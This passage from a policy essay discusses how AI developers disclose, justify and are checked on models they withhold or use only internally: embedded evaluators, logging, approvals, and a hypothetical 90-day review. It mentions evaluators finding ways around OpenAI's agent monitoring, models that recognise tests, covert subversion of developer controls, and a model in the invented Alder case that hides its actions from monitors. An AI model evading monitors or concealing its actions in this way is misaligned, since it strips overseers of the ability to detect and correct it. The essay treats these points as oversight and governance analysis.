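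Pistillo relies on recital 97 to connect systems to models, and his opponents rely on its exemption. The European Commission seems to accept both parts. Its *General FAQ* extends the rules to models "used for internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties", and to those that affect people's rights in the EU. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but a court could still disagree.

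Whether Model 2 qualified for the exemption would depend largely on the meaning of "essential". Anthropic could argue that it sold Claude before Model 2 existed, so it cannot need Model 2 to provide Claude. A regulator could reply that Model 2 generates data and writes code, and that some of this may go into the next Claude. The regulator's argument would be stronger if Anthropic trained a commercial model on that data. But a model could hardly be essential to a product if the company had none, so a developer that kept all its models internal would have the best claim to the exemption.

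### Where a model can slip through

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and in a proposed federal act. The first is unclear scope. The California and New York laws both refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company, but neither defines the word. Suppose 30 researchers run a model day and night, while 3,000 other employees each ask it one question a week. A company could call either use extensive, or neither.

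Companies usually release the models they sell in distinct versions, but they can change an internal model every day. California and New York let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. If a company sets its threshold at a five-point rise in a test score, it can raise the score by nine points over three months, three points at a time, without reaching the threshold. The next quarterly summary sent to officials may reflect the total, but it won't include the test results.

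The third gap is that officials can't ask about a model they have never heard of. Under the federal proposal, the Department of Energy could demand code, training data and model weights, but it would have to know which company to ask. New York's register will help, though it lists only companies, not their models. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

A developer with no customers is a bigger problem for officials than Anthropic or OpenAI, which they can easily find without a register. California requires quarterly summaries only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could keep a very powerful model to itself for years without having to file one. It would still have to report critical incidents if its model was above the computing threshold.

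Kwon and Casper suggest that a company's duty to report a model could depend on how the company uses it, for instance whether it relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would be a better guide to danger than whether the model is on sale, but officials would have to trust the company's description. Officials could instead require a report once a company uses more than a set amount of computing power to run a model. That would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

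### Fifteen questions, and the answers for Model 2

None of these laws gives companies a full list of what to report about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose one with fifteen questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table applies these questions to Model 2, using press coverage of Anthropic's August risk report and thezvi's commentary on it. "Unknown" means those sources don't answer the question, though the full report may.

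| Category | Question | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is it related to the company's public models? | Unknown |
| | How does it score on public tests relevant to automating AI research? | Unknown; 62.8% on Anthropic's own test of how well it could substitute for researchers |
| | What share of the computing power for running models internally does it use? | Unknown |
| | How do its abilities differ from those of public models? | 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on a general index, and better at many internal tasks |
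| Usage | What tasks does it do? | Coding and data generation, heavily |
| | How long does it work without human direction? | Unknown |
| | What share of changes to the training process do human experts review, and how? | Unknown |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply? | Better-controlled settings at first; automated monitors cover much of the work of Anthropic's agents |
| | How has the company tried to defeat them? | Unknown |
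| | How does it score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor it? | Unknown |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? | Unknown |
| | What rules and reporting channels apply to employees? | Unknown |
| | What behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond? | Researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week across the company; planned responses unknown |
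| | How often does the company review its practices? | It reviews models before internal use and publishes periodic risk reports; the rest is unknown |
| | Who has access? | Staff; their number and seniority are unknown |

Only two questions have reasonably full answers: what Model 2 does and how it compares with other models. That is more than outsiders know about most unreleased models. But the answers on safeguards mostly describe Anthropic as a whole, so they don't show whether Model 2 gets closer supervision than a weaker model would.

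Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to system cards. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but Model 2 was not released.

The words "or sooner" matter because a developer that reported only every 90 days could start using a model, gain an advantage from it and release it before the next report was due. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it. Pistillo cites METR's finding that, in early 2026, internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. If that is typical, many periods of exclusive use would fit between two quarterly reports.

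### Signs of private advantage

Charnock and colleagues designed their list mainly to show whether internal use is safe, but some answers would also show who gains from it. If the internal model is much better than anything on sale, its owner has an advantage over rivals, and the tasks it is used for suggest where that advantage lies. Charnock and colleagues also ask approximately how many people have access and how senior they are, and give concentrated control as a reason. Giving a model to five executives raises different concerns from giving it to 2,000 engineers.

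The paper's question about computing power would be less useful for measuring private advantage, because it covers only the computing a company spends on running models for its own staff. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing for running models and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for its own work. Of those 40, 30 go to models that customers can also use and 10 go to an unreleased one. Under the paper's broad definition, all 40 could count as internal deployment if the models do research and engineering, so the company would report 100% of its internal computing. But the unreleased model uses only a quarter of the internal computing and a tenth of the total. To measure private advantage, a company would have to report the computing used by the unreleased model separately, along with the amount that goes to customers.

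One paper considers asking how long each internal model has been in use, but gives this question lower priority. The answer is one of the most important facts for judging private advantage, because a company's lead can grow for as long as it has the better model to itself. The company could report the date when staff first used the model for real work and the date when outsiders could first use one as good.

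They also named four questions that companies should answer first, because the answers would be useful and carry little risk. Three are about monitoring, safeguards and human review. Readers would learn much about a company's lead only from the answer to the fourth, which is about how internal models differ from public ones. A company could answer all four without revealing that only its leaders had access.

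The full list also omits questions about lobbying, trading and plans to compete with customers. A company could mention lobbying under "tasks", but it could also hide it under a general heading such as "research assistance". The list also has no questions about whether any user is exempt from logging, or whether leaders can use a model that the safety team cannot. Questions like these would test for the misuse that Davidson and his co-authors fear, and an honest company could answer most of them with a yes or no.

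### The costs of telling

Companies have some good reasons not to disclose how they use models internally. If a developer reveals that an internal model belongs to a new family, rivals may learn of a large training run long before the product's release. Describing how the model helps with training could also reveal a method that took years to develop.

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish general descriptions, or wait a little before publishing. Companies already choose to publish some information of this kind. Anthropic revealed that staff using Mythos Preview felt about four times as productive on average, and OpenAI said that it had used Codex to debug a training run. Requiring companies to report a similar level of detail would probably not do them serious harm.

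The danger of theft and sabotage is harder to dismiss. A detailed account of a company's monitoring would help a thief, and a misaligned model might learn from it how to avoid detection. The paper distinguishes training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from the specific defences that catch misbehaviour. A company could say that it had tried to defeat its own monitors and was fixing the weaknesses, without explaining how to get past them.

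Disclosure could also speed up the race between developers. If OpenAI announced that half its computing power now went to internal research, Anthropic might feel it had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting such figures only in general terms, or only to regulators. But secrecy could speed up the race too, because rivals may assume the worst about what they can't see. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

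Requiring a company to publish every fault it finds also gives it a reason not to look very hard. This is a good argument for letting it report some faults in confidence, especially before it has fixed them.

The proposed solution to most of these problems is to give the public a summary and give regulators or trusted reviewers the details. Banks and their supervisors already exchange confidential records this way. But California's and New York's regulators will get only summaries too, and regulators whose job is to prevent catastrophes have little reason to ask whether a company is using its model to undercut its customers. If only regulators see the details, the people who would lose from exclusive use may never learn of it.

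A public summary can also mislead without saying anything false, and METR thought Anthropic's public August report understated the company's acceleration. A summary is more trustworthy if someone who has seen the full version is free to say when it is misleading.

A company could publish some facts about its internal use at very little risk. For example, it could say that about 900 engineers had used an unreleased model since 3 March, that the model was much better at coding than anything on sale, that nobody had used it for lobbying or trading, and that the safety team had full access to it. A thief would learn little from this beyond the model's existence, and a rival would learn nothing about how to build one.

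The company might still want to delay the announcement to protect its plans. But if METR's average holds, a two-month delay would often last as long as the advantage. The company should therefore notify the regulator on the day staff start using the model for real work, even if the public has to wait.

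## Who should decide to withhold a model, and who should check the decision?

A company could tell the public everything about its use of a withheld model and still treat people unfairly. Suppose it announces that 50 employees are using the model to build competitors to its own customers' products, and will do so for as long as the company likes. The customers can't do anything about it. When Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's help with AI research, angry users got it to change course within days, and they could have switched to another company. Model 2 has no customers outside Anthropic, so nobody has that kind of influence over how the company uses it.

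A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when they would have chosen differently. Disclosure helps, because people can't judge a decision they don't know about. They also need some assurance that whoever decided was not just acting out of self-interest, and a way to get a bad decision changed.

### Six conditions

A company should give public reasons for withholding a model. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, for example that a test task resembles the real danger. They were writing about claims that a model is safe, but the claim that a model is too dangerous to sell depends on similar assumptions. They also think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well, so a company that gives honest reasons will often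 have to admit uncertainty.

Whoever decides whether to withhold a model should not gain from the outcome. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that no frontier developer should decide whether to release its own model. AISI's experts had found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI. Hashim was worried about dangerous releases, but a company that benefits from exclusive use of a model also has a conflict of interest when it decides to withhold it.

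Limits on outsiders should also apply inside the company wherever the same danger exists there. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of this, telling Mills that the company is responsible for its own use of models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on how to test very capable models and how to look for flaws in each model's safety case before anyone uses it.

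People who lose out when a model is withheld need a way to challenge the decision. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats power as more legitimate if others can still check or undo it, and outsiders can fairly hold Anthropic to the same standard. For example, a hospital software firm that a withheld model could have protected would need someone to complain to who is obliged to respond.

The decision should also expire unless somebody renews it. Charnock and colleagues ask for a new report on internal use every 90 days. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for regular outside assessment of the risks from internal use across the industry. An expiry date would go further than either proposal, because the company would have to justify continuing to withhold the model.

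Finally, the public should get some of the benefits of a model it can't use. The products idea that Mills reported would provide some, but the company would profit from it. Free help for people who cannot pay, such as open-source maintainers, would be better evidence of good faith.

### Boards and trusts

A company's board is the nearest check on its executives, but directors must also consider shareholders. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it must consult before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy and which can request an outside review of a risk report. Neither power lets the Trust stop the company from withholding a model or using one internally.

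The Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report. thezvi thinks it should at least request one next time. The trustees may have had good reasons, but this report disclosed Model 2, and it is hard to think of a better occasion for a review. An outside reviewer might have noticed sooner that the report understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating. If every risk report on an unreleased model automatically went to outside review, the trustees would not have to confront the company each time.

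### What METR's review could establish

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outside reviewer can do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a flaw in the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

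Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One participant had never directly said so, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also noted that following up only with people whose answers implied danger could bias the results in one direction, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

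METR considered the small sample a minor problem. It was more concerned that the answers were coarse and that employees might misjudge how AI affects their work, as its own earlier research suggested. Surveying 160 employees with the same answer options would not have fixed either problem. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked an important possibility, that research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

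METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It might not have been able to reach a conclusion about a withheld model, which would have had no public use to examine.

The review began on 6 March, and METR published it 63 days later, on 8 May. Internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average, so a review at that pace would often arrive just as exclusive use was ending. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It did not do so or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. METR had already arranged that companies could not block its Frontier Risk Report, though it acknowledged that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

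### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sees only the finished model may miss what went wrong in training. Apollo Research argued in autumn 2026 that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier. It wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

On 12 September Amodei pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Under Anthropic's plan, embedded evaluators can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If a company kept a model for its own use, an evaluator could see which teams had it and what they did with it.

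Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They seem right, since Accenture would risk its joint business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract by publishing a damaging report. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, but such a rule cannot help when the whole firm has the interest.

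Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. Security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But METR established that Anthropic's public report was misleading about the pace of the company's research, so a small team can still find something important if it chooses a narrow question.

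OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and let them use only OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several ways around the company's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed from it.

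On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
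| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help find faults in training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, the company limits whom they may talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For a withheld model, the restriction on Transluce may matter most, because the public could learn least about exactly the models it cannot test.

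Apollo negotiated some useful protections. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not because the material makes it look bad. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say that it refused.

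Apollo's broader proposal, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, is to organise this work around specific claims, which evaluators test and report on in public. At OpenAI it is testing four:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

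A specific claim is harder to evade than a general invitation to look around. The claim about internal use also covers a period when there are no customers to notice trouble. But the four claims concern only what the model does by itself, so all four could be true even if executives were using an obedient model to undermine a regulator. Embedded evaluators would also need to test other claims, such as that every employee's use is logged and that nobody has used the model for undeclared lobbying.

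Better access will not settle whether test results can be trusted or how evaluators should be paid. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is hard to tell whether results hold outside the test. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may learn to hide that they do. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found no settled way to pay evaluators. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common fund, would at least stop each company from choosing and paying its own evaluator.

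### The White House accord and the courts

On 29 September, President Trump unveiled a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord was a sign that no federal regulation would follow for now.

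The accord has had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge, which had promised more. A weak common standard can do harm because a company can meet it while retreating from a stronger promise of its own.

A court, unlike an evaluator, can order a company to hand over records and change its behaviour. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. But a lawsuit usually begins after the harm and can take years, so it would rarely settle in time whether a company should withhold a model.

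### Common limits on training

Pachocki's proposal would apply before developers have a finished model to withhold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he asked developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Altman backed him. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026), Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and had called for governments to coordinate on AI development.

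The limits would rest partly on log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a better one would score lower. The table uses the figures that Free Press Journal reports from Pachocki's post. The middle column converts them, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

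| Log-perplexity | Equivalent chance given to the right token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Anthropic said it weakened its pledge to pause because a company that stops alone gets overtaken. A shared limit would address that problem. It would also restrain companies' own use, since no company would have a model beyond the limit to keep for itself.

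But companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the −ln(p) values for the whole passage add up to 100 for each. If one company's method splits the passage into 125 tokens, its model averages 0.80 per token. If the other's splits it into 145, its model averages 0.69 and may have crossed a limit that the first has not. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring performance per byte of text instead.

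The objection that perplexity covers only pre-training is harder to answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was far more useful. Developers made most of that progress in later stages of training. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman added that companies under such a limit would keep improving their methods, so a thief who stole those methods could quickly end the pause. He would rather cap computing power.

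International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also doesn't specify which safety milestone would lift the limit or who would verify it. Still, OpenAI published its own scores, which let rivals see how far it has got, and Microsoft soon published a score too. Anthropic had not, though thezvi points out that securities law restricts what it can say until mid-December, after its share sale. Until companies agree on limits, each decides for itself how to use the models it has trained.

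### Preventing misuse by the company's own leaders

Evaluators and regulators will learn little if a company's leaders can use a model without being recorded. The company should log everyone's use, including the chief executive's, and store the logs where the people recorded in them cannot edit them. Somebody outside the management chain should read a sample. Amodei's idea of holding individuals accountable for large amounts of computing power would also help, because a big secret project needs a lot of it.

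Sensitive uses should require approval from several people. If each of three approvers would allow a bad request 20% of the time, and they judge independently, all three would allow it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three owe their jobs to the executive who is asking, they are not independent, and the figure could be much closer to 20%. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

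No model should be available only to leaders, and at least a few safety researchers should have as much access to each model as any executive has.

A model's refusal to help anyone seize power is a safeguard only if leaders cannot freely switch to a helpful-only version or order a small retraining run that removes the refusal. Both steps should require the same approvals as other sensitive uses.

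Checking the decision depends on employees being able to report what they see. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators lose a source of evidence if staff fear for their jobs. A company could name in advance the evaluators any employee may contact, and promise in writing that telling them about a danger will never count as a leak.

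### Would government control be any better?

A government could make the decision instead of the people who gain from withholding a model. The main objection is that this could move the concentration of power to the government rather than reduce it, and Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state too. Anthropic says the June order against Fable 5 came without specific reasons. Governments can also gain from a withheld model, because a security agency might want the model's hacking abilities for itself.

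A country can reply to this objection by dividing the authority, as many do with courts, legislatures and central banks. One possible division is:

| Power | Who holds it | What the holder may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | The company | Extend the withholding by itself |
| Delaying a release or limiting internal use | A civilian regulator | Use the model for its own ends |
| Inspecting records and publishing findings | Outside evaluators | Do other business with the company |
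| Hearing challenges and overturning decisions | A court or tribunal | Act on secret reasons that neither side can contest |

Divided authority is slower, which could be dangerous if a model turned out to be unsafe and someone had to act quickly. The regulator could have the power to issue emergency orders that lapse after 14 days unless it gives reasons a court can examine. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify its order of 12 June by 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

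Dividing the powers would achieve little if one president could appoint and dismiss everyone involved. In the United States, the more immediate problem is that the federal government has not claimed most of these powers. Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", and under the accord they still choose their own auditors.

### A model under review for 90 days

In this invented case, a company called Alder has published a rule to withhold any model that completes a simulated network attack in more than half of its attempts. Its newest model succeeds in seven out of ten. The model also finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and is very good at AI research.

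- **Day 1:** Alder withholds the model and notifies the regulator. It publishes its reason and two conditions for release. Outside testers must fail to get past the safeguards in 200 hours of trying, and maintainers must have patched 800 of the flaws. The regulator appoints three reviewers with no stake in Alder or its rivals. Staff may use the model to fix software and test safeguards, but not to build its successor.
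- **Day 20:** A maker of hospital software complains to the reviewers that it has no access. They tell Alder to scan the firm's code at no charge, without giving it the model.
- **Day 45:** An embedded evaluator finds in the logs that a vice-president used the model to draft messages to legislators about a disclosure bill. Alder removes his access, and the evaluator publishes the finding.
- **Day 75:** Outside testers begin work on the safeguards.
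- **Day 90:** The reviewers decide and publish their reasons. Alder or anyone the decision harms can appeal to a court.

Alder's stated reason for withholding the model is that outsiders could misuse it, so safety alone might not require the ban on building a successor. The ban is meant to keep Alder from benefiting by prolonging the delay. If the model made Alder's research 1.25 times as fast as its rivals', three months of exclusive use would add about three weeks to its lead. Alder can fairly object that a careless rival may get ahead in the meantime, and the reviewers could relax the ban if Alder showed them evidence of that.

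| What the reviewers find on day 90 | Decision | Alder's own use |
|---|---|---|
| The testers failed, and maintainers have patched 840 flaws | Release with safeguards | The research ban ends on the day of release |
| The testers got through after 60 hours, and maintainers have patched 610 flaws | Renew for another 90 days | The ban stays, and Alder pays for more patching |
| The model has been hiding its actions from Alder's monitors | Shut the model down | Staff lose access, and a few researchers study it on isolated computers |

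The reviewers might also fail to agree. If the model then went on sale automatically, it could put the public at risk. If Alder could keep using it internally as before, the company would have little reason to help the reviewers reach a decision. The safest default is to keep the model off the market and limit Alder to patching and testing until the reviewers decide.

A fixed date can also be too late. If a rival published the weights of an equally capable model on day 70, attackers would already have the abilities Alder was withholding, while many defenders would not. The reviewers should meet that week and consider giving defenders access at once.
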